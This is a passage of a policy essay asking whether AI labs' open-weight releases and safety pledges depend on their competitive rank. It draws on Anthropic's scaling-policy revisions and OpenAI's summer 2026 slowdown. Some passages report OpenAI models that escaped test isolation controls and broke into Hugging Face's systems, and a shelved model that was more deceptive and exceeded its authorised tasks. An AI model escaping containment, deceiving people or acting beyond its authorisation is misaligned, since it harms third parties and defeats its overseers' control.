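| DeepSeek | 32 | Open | Access; a hedge fund backs it | Founder said in 2024 that it would stay open |
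| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 32 | Open | Access and installations for customers | Main model closed in 2024 |
| Alibaba | Among the leading open models | Mixed | Online shopping and cloud computing | Largest models closed in 2025 |
| Amazon | Best American open model on coding | Open | Online shopping and cloud computing | Earlier Nova models closed |
| Mistral | 26 | Open | Access and services to businesses | Open at first, flagship closed in 2024 |
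| Reflection | Behind Mistral on all 12 of Amazon's tests | Open | Mainly investors' money | Promised in 2025 to build open frontier models |
| Nvidia | Last on all 12 of Amazon's tests | Open | Chips | Opens its Nemotron models |

If the top three developers count as leaders, the claim predicts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their flagship models closed and that the other ten developers release theirs openly. Ten of the 13 cases fit. Meta and xAI do not, because they trail but keep their best models closed. Alibaba is unclear because *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists its Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models, but the company has kept some of its largest models closed.

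Excluding Alibaba, seven developers are open and five are closed. If openness were unrelated to rank, the chance that all three leaders would be closed would be 5/12 × 4/11 × 3/10, or about 4.5%. This calculation overstates the evidence somewhat because it treats each developer as a separate case, while Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu watch one another closely and work under the same government and chip shortage. Excluding those three raises the chance to about 12%.

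In this snapshot, a developer's rank predicts openness better than its source of income does. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so releasing open models should cost them little revenue, but their best models are closed. Moonshot, Zhipu and Mistral sell access to models that anyone can download. Income best explains the companies at the extremes: Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on selling closed models, and Nvidia, which sells chips that models run on.

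### What happened when a developer's rank changed

Mistral is the best case for the claim. The French company became known in 2023 for models that anyone could download. In February 2024 it launched Mistral Large without the weights, presented it as second only to GPT-4 among models available through an API, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. It later fell well behind, and has released the weights of its last two large models, Large 3 in December 2025 and Large 4 in October 2026. Large 4 scores less than half as much as the leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Meta has clearly followed this pattern of closing its flagship when near the front and opening it again after falling behind. Mistral's business may have changed too, since many of its customers are European companies and governments that want to run models on their own computers.

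DeepSeek, by contrast, kept its promise of openness after a sharp rise. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company would not turn to closed models. Few people outside China had heard of DeepSeek then, and he could not have known how it would rank. Six months later, R1 brought the company close to OpenAI, and it kept releasing weights. However, DeepSeek did not have to depend on sales, because a hedge fund backed it, and it never overtook the best closed models.

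Moonshot is a harder test, because it got nearer to the top and does depend on sales. When it began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, its own benchmarks showed the model about level with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release the following day. So Moonshot apparently believed it had caught up, and it still gave away its best model within two weeks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights, a safety precaution that did not involve closing the model.

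Zhipu's releases are weaker evidence of the same kind. In June its GLM-5.2 scored 51, seven points above the next open model, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). Zhipu still released the weights of the model's successor, GLM-5.3. But Zhipu led only the open developers, and it would have had trouble selling a closed model that trailed the American ones.

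Several companies have kept their models closed while trailing. Anthropic and Google were both well behind OpenAI when GPT-4 came out in 2023, and neither opened its flagship. Both have since led the field, or shared the lead, and kept the same policy. Their current rank therefore cannot have caused that policy, even though the table lists both as fitting cases.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, has opened old models and kept new ones. It released Grok-1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. At the trial the following spring he acknowledged that the advanced versions were still closed. His company was then doing roughly what he had accused OpenAI of doing, but from a lower rank.

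Amazon switched from closed to open weights with Ergo, and no change in rank explains the switch. Its earlier Nova models were closed, according to Faisal's *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (2026). Those models trailed, and so does Ergo, which EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) places fourth among open models and 32nd overall on one index of agent tasks.

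Amazon's cloud business is a more likely reason for the change, because a free model can still bring in paying customers. Customers can download Ergo or rent it through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) describes a faster mode that runs on Amazon's own chips and produces 2,200 tokens per second, compared with just over 400 for the standard version. *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a report that Amazon optimised the model for those chips and that running it elsewhere may not be easy at first.

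### Small models and complete openness

Google openly releases its small Gemma models and sells access to Gemini. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss, and almost every explanation predicts this choice. Anthropic is the more informative case because it has not openly released even a small model. Its rank cannot explain the difference, since OpenAI and Google are also at the front.

Some non-profit and public projects release their weights, data and training code. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that did this with a national model trained on public supercomputers. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, does the same with its OLMo models. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla checked met the Open Source Initiative's requirement on data, so these projects go well beyond what trailing companies usually do. Principle, or the terms of public funding, explains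 their openness better than competition does. But none of these projects has ever led, so nobody knows whether they would stay open if they did.

### Who signed the July letter

In July 2026 American officials were debating how to respond to Chinese open models, and some reportedly considered banning companies from using them. On 24 July, a group of 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The signatories accepted that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argued that closed models can also fail or leak, and that people defending against cyberattacks need capable models of their own. That month Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had used them to analyse an attack on its systems after closed models refused to do so.

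Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and Reflection signed on the first day, but the three leaders did not. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that those three would gain most from a crackdown on open models.

That division lasted only a weekend. Google and OpenAI added their names, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the total at 235 companies by 2 August. The August version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also lists Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic is the only one of the table's nine developers from outside China that did not sign. The four Chinese developers did not sign either, but they had little reason to join a letter about American leadership.

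The companies that signed the letter asked the government to act but did not commit to releasing any model, so OpenAI and Google could support it and keep their flagship models closed. Signing is therefore poor evidence of what a company will do. Amazon signed and opened Ergo four months later, but it may well have planned to do so anyway.

Axios suggested that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. That fits the first day's signatories fairly well. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, and Microsoft, which organised the letter, rents out computers to run them on. After the weekend, though, the signatories included two of the three leading sellers of closed models.

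Anthropic's rank, its income and its stated beliefs could each explain its absence equally well. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He said his main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, whether or not it released the weights. He also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which would help Anthropic keep a lead. But Anthropic also kept its models closed when it was behind, so its views on openness probably do not come from its rank alone.

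### Chinese developers that held weights back

If companies close their models as they draw level, some Chinese developers should have started doing so in 2026, and a few did. The newsletter ChinaTalk observed in April that some Chinese labs were keeping the weights of their latest models private, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. ChinaTalk attributed this to cost, concluding that the labs would not be able to afford to train expensive models and then give them away.

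Chinese government policy soon became another possible reason. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, cites a July Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu and discussed limiting overseas access to their most advanced models. One option was to bar public release altogether. In October, Beijing published draft export controls on AI. Later that month, CNAS published *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, introducing it by calling the draft a sign of a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open weights.

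*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the draft export rules exempt technology already public through open-source releases and offer simpler licences for open-source exports, which makes them milder than the title suggests. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after the draft and released the weights on schedule. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) had noted in August that observers had been predicting a crackdown since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, but open releases had continued.

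Of the three possible reasons for the April closures, revenue has the best support, though state policy may matter more from now on. Rank explains little about which Chinese companies closed, because Moonshot, the one that came closest to the American leaders, stayed open. But rank may affect government policy. Officials were discussing only the most advanced models, and a government has little reason to restrict exports of models that foreigners can easily surpass. China as a whole might therefore behave as the trailing account predicts, sharing while it is behind and restricting access as it catches up, even if its individual companies do not.

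Most Chinese developers also have reasons to stay open that have little to do with the quality of their models. American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips, so they cannot serve every customer themselves. Suppose a lab has enough chips for 100 customers and 300 want its model. If the other 200 run the model on someone else's computers, the lab loses no fees it could have earned, and more people come to depend on its technology. An expert quoted by Scientific American made a similar argument about Moonshot but added that the chip shortage does not fully explain Chinese openness.

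The Chinese government has its own interest in this arrangement. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes open release as a way to make up for scarce hardware by letting developers around the world improve Chinese models. It also reports the view that open weights help Chinese chips compete with Nvidia's. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the strategy to how Huawei sold telecoms equipment, since a free model draws customers to the paid products around it.

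A developer that needs more money can also raise its prices instead of closing its models. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6, the first such rise that Mozilla recorded by an open developer. Not every Chinese company has become more closed. Baidu had pursued a closed strategy but has since released the weights of some of its flagship models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

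### Other causes of the same pattern

Rank and income tend to go together across developers too. *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (World Economic Forum, 2026) attributes about 88% of American companies' paid use of models to three providers. Its author heads AI governance at Reflection, a competitor of those providers, and so has an interest in stressing their dominance. The three are probably Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If so, the companies with the most rank to lose from openness also have the most sales to lose.

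Nvidia arguably should not count as an example of a developer opening its models because it trails. It would gain from open models at any rank, since whoever runs them needs chips. The same is partly true of Amazon, which sells computing capacity and its own chips. Without these two and the four Chinese developers, seven companies remain. Five are closed (the three leaders, plus Meta and xAI) and two are open (Mistral and Reflection). With so few companies, all three leaders would be closed by chance about 29% of the time.

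Publishing models could also affect which companies lead. A company that publishes its best work may lose its lead, or may never gain one because it earns too little to pay for the next model. Closed companies would then end up at the top even if none had closed to protect a lead. Moonshot's progress is evidence against a strong version of this idea. The company rose from the middle of the open group in June to within a few points of the leader in October, on the index used at the time, while giving its models away. Meta's rise offers little support for the idea either, because Meta had already done most of its catching up when it launched its first closed flagship. But neither company has led the whole field, and rivals have more to copy from a leader.

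## Pledges to hold back or to help a rival

A company loses little by being open when it trails, but holding back is easiest with a safe lead. Suppose a lab needs to pause for three months to fix a safety problem while its rivals keep working. If it is six months ahead, it will still lead afterward, but if it is only one month ahead, it will end up two months behind. A lab that is a year behind can promise to pause at some dangerous level of capability without much worry, because the leaders will reach that level first.

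If these pledges depend on a company's position in the race, companies should promise restraint while they are well behind, keep the promise if they gain a large lead, and weaken it in a close race. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader likewise takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. A promise to help whoever is ahead requires nothing of a company while it leads, so the company should lose interest in the promise when its lead disappears. If companies instead hold back because they fear doing harm, their rank should make little difference to their pledges.

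### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it feared a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) "without time for adequate safety precautions". By AGI it meant highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

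OpenAI meant to be at the cutting edge, but in early 2018 its founders thought Google was far ahead, so they had reason to expect that the clause might one day apply. They also left themselves a way out, because OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close to AGI and safety-conscious, and could deny either.

OpenAI's charter clause on helping a rival was useful to the company while it was leading. *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, published a few weeks before GPT-4 in 2023, cited the clause and a cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to align OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome. No rival was then close enough for OpenAI to have to act on the promise.

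Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 without the promise to step aside. The Charter on OpenAI's website still included the clause in June, so it is unclear whether the promise stands. The timing fits the prediction, because OpenAI no longer had a large lead when it published the new principles.

Altman's beliefs may also have changed. Euronews quotes a blog post from the same month in which he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and argued for sharing the technology so that nobody holds the ring. The Charter's clause assumes that one project will build AGI first and that others should help it finish safely. Someone who thinks no single project should have that much power has less reason to promise to help one.

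Anthropic is the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help today, since it presents itself as safety-focused and has had the top model on the Artificial Analysis index since September. OpenAI has continued to compete with it. That breaks the promise only if OpenAI believes Anthropic is both close to AGI and safety-conscious, and outsiders cannot check whether it does.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

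Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In March 2023, the company wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress in that area. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

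Holding Claude back probably seemed a small sacrifice in 2022, when there was no popular chatbot for it to compete with. It may have turned out to be a large one, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became the best-known company in the field. Some outsiders thought Anthropic had promised never to push the frontier forward, but many of its employees disputed that it had. The company has since released several of the most capable models available, but its early statements were too vague for anyone to prove that it broke a promise.

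Anthropic made a much more exact promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level had its own safeguards against theft and misuse. If Anthropic could build a model before it had the safeguards for that model's level, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

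Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it grew fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning at about one-sixth of the computing power at which the model would become dangerous. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

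In its 2023 text, Anthropic pledged not to lower its standard because of rivals' conduct. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it would judge a model's danger as if other companies' language models did not exist. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

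Anthropic was well behind OpenAI when it made this promise. It expected the level 3 rules to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two, and could not know whether it would lead or trail by then. This is close to the situation in which generous promises are likely under the regret account.

### How the promise weakened

Anthropic changed the promise gradually. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in distinct steps. By May 2025 the policy also had a footnote in which Anthropic wrote that if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would be small. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press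 the US government to act. This reversed the reasoning of 2023, although the promise to pause training remained.

Anthropic first applied its level 3 safeguards that same month. Shortly beforehand, it narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of customers was the greater danger. That may be correct, but the company relaxed the requirement just before it took effect.

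On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with a third version, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall short. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own commitments include publishing regular reports on risk and maintaining or improving its existing level 3 protections.

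In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but that did not prove they were dangerous.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so governments had not stepped in as it had hoped.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The think tank RAND had judged the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

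The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

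The revision fits the prediction fairly well. Anthropic made the promise when it was far behind and withdrew it when it was in a close race with Google and OpenAI. But the company was also getting closer to capabilities that would have required safeguards it did not know how to build. It might have needed to revise the policy for that reason even with a comfortable lead, though the lead would have given it time to wait.

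### What Anthropic still promises

An appendix to the new policy sets out what Anthropic will do in particular competitive situations. The appendix's two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic mainly uses this term for AI that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that seems to be doubling the pace of AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay if the race is close and even one competitor is careless,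 although it says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances.

Anthropic thus promises restraint most firmly where holding back would least hurt its competitive position. In the earlier example, the lab that is six months ahead would use its lead to make its model safer, while the lab that is one month ahead could carry on. The promise could still matter a great deal, since a company with a large lead might otherwise use it to gain profit or power. But Anthropic alone decides whether its lead is significant, and the promise applies only if it has clear evidence about rivals' unreleased models.

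### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI included a similar exception in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets safety rules for its most powerful models. OpenAI wrote that it might lower its own requirements if it could rigorously confirm that a rival had released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

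Under a less conspicuous passage, OpenAI's safety advisers consider the existing risk from other companies' models when they decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. This passage may matter more often, because they can do this for any model without the company announcing that it is lowering its standards. Anthropic had ruled out this comparison in 2023.

The first condition is also weaker than it seems, because several labs can each meet it while the total risk rises. If five labs relax their safeguards and each adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, each can plausibly call its own contribution small, but together they add about five points.

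Google DeepMind (2025) likewise called the security of advanced models "a collective-action problem" when it announced the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It argued that one developer's security measures are worth much less to society if others do not adopt them. This gives a company a reason to spend less on security when rivals are careless, but Google's wording is vaguer than OpenAI's about when that would happen. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework twice, most recently in April 2026.

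The table compares what the policies require when a company has a very dangerous model and its safeguards are not yet good enough.

| Situation | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lead | Pause | Delay until the model is safe or the lead is gone | Keep to its full requirements |
| Close race, every rival careful | Pause | Delay until its precautions match theirs | Keep to its full requirements |
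| Close race, a rival careless | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | No promise to delay | May lower its requirements, but must stay above the rival |

OpenAI's exception depends on how its rivals behave and would apply even if OpenAI were leading. Only Anthropic's 2026 policy depends explicitly on the company's own lead.

### Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview

Companies sometimes hold back more than their pledges require. In April 2026, less than two months after it withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to help them secure their software. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker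 model.

Whether Anthropic led or trailed in April depends on which models one counts. Its best widely available model was slightly behind those of Google and OpenAI. But Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If its rivals were following the trend, Anthropic could wait two months and still be ahead at exploiting flaws.

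The restriction delayed general sales of Anthropic's strongest model by about two months, during which OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Anthropic doesn't seem to have lost its position, because by September it had the top models on the Artificial Analysis index. It also gained attention and goodwill from the organisations it helped, much as OpenAI gained attention by withholding GPT-2. A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it for its own research, so a limited release is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause in training.

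The episode fits both explanations, because a company that feared misuse would have restricted the model, and a self-interested company with a temporary lead in a dangerous skill might have done the same. But it is evidence against the view that Anthropic would no longer let safety delay a launch after weakening its written promise.

### OpenAI slows down while it is behind

OpenAI's conduct that summer is a harder test, because the company held back in a close race. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, cited two developments. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and there was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A later OpenAI policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, explained that the models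 had been running with reduced safeguards in an internal test and got past the controls meant to isolate them, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

For two weeks, OpenAI paused the training that prepares models for release, and it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Many other experiments with Astra stopped until they could meet a tougher security standard. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power OpenAI needed. If every task takes 20% more computing power, a lab with a fixed supply of chips gets about a sixth less done.

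This partly kept a promise. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it would halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August it was still rewriting the framework, and Astra was already near the threshold. Rewriting a rule just as it begins to apply could make it either stricter or easier to meet. Axios reported that OpenAI described its changes as tightening standards.

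OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On 28 September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

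By late October, GPT-6 Astra was behind the best models from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot on the Artificial Analysis index. By holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a chance to improve its position while two rivals launched stronger models, though outsiders do not know how the model would have scored. OpenAI recovered to second place in November with GPT-6.2 Astra. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases.

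This delay is the best evidence that restraint does not depend only on rank, since a company that held back only when it had little to lose would have released the model. The company may also have had self-interested reasons to wait. Business customers have little use for a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and another incident soon after the Hugging Face break-in could have brought lawsuits or tougher government action. But both reasons depend on fear of the consequences of an unsafe release, which a company can have at any rank. The delay was also short, and a company willing to lose a month in a close race might still refuse to lose a year.

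### Is a conditional pledge more honest?

Anthropic defends its revision partly on grounds of honesty. It says it could have kept the old structure and defined the highest safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but this would have undermined the policy's spirit. If the company knew it wouldn't stop while careless rivals overtook it, an absolute promise to pause would have misled anyone who relied on it. A conditional promise lets employees, governments and competitors see in advance when the company will hold back.

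Companies may also be more likely to keep mutual promises, judging by Bova and colleagues' model of the windfall clause and Faillo and colleagues' experiments. A promise to be as careful as one's rivals resembles a mutual promise more than an unconditional promise does.

The objection to conditional pledges is that every lab can wait for the others. If four labs each promise to take full precautions if the other three do, they all keep their promises whether all four are careful or all four are careless. Once they are careless, no lab's promise gives it a reason to become careful first. Anthropic's pledge is especially easy to escape because it applies only if there is strong evidence that all relevant competitors are careful, so a single careless competitor releases Anthropic. Anthropic's fixed commitments and OpenAI's duty to keep its standards above its rival's limit how far standards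 can fall, but they do little to raise them.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI labs worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Anthropic employees had told outsiders that the old policy bound the company like Odysseus tied to the mast, a promise meant to hold when the company most wanted to escape it. Anthropic could reply that it had always called the policy a living document and had followed its own procedure for changing it.

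An unconditional promise can also influence rivals in ways a conditional one may not. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy, and that the approach later informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. So the promise had some effect before Anthropic withdrew it, even though the company never had to make the long pause that would have tested it.

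Both companies now want governments to help solve the problem of which lab holds back first. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers and judge their safety cases. In October 2026 OpenAI called for "pacing the frontier" through collective action among the leading labs and government measures to encourage and monitor it. Under either arrangement, a company that held back would lose less ground because its rivals would have to hold back too. But until a government is ready to adopt a common rule, a company gives up very little by asking for one.
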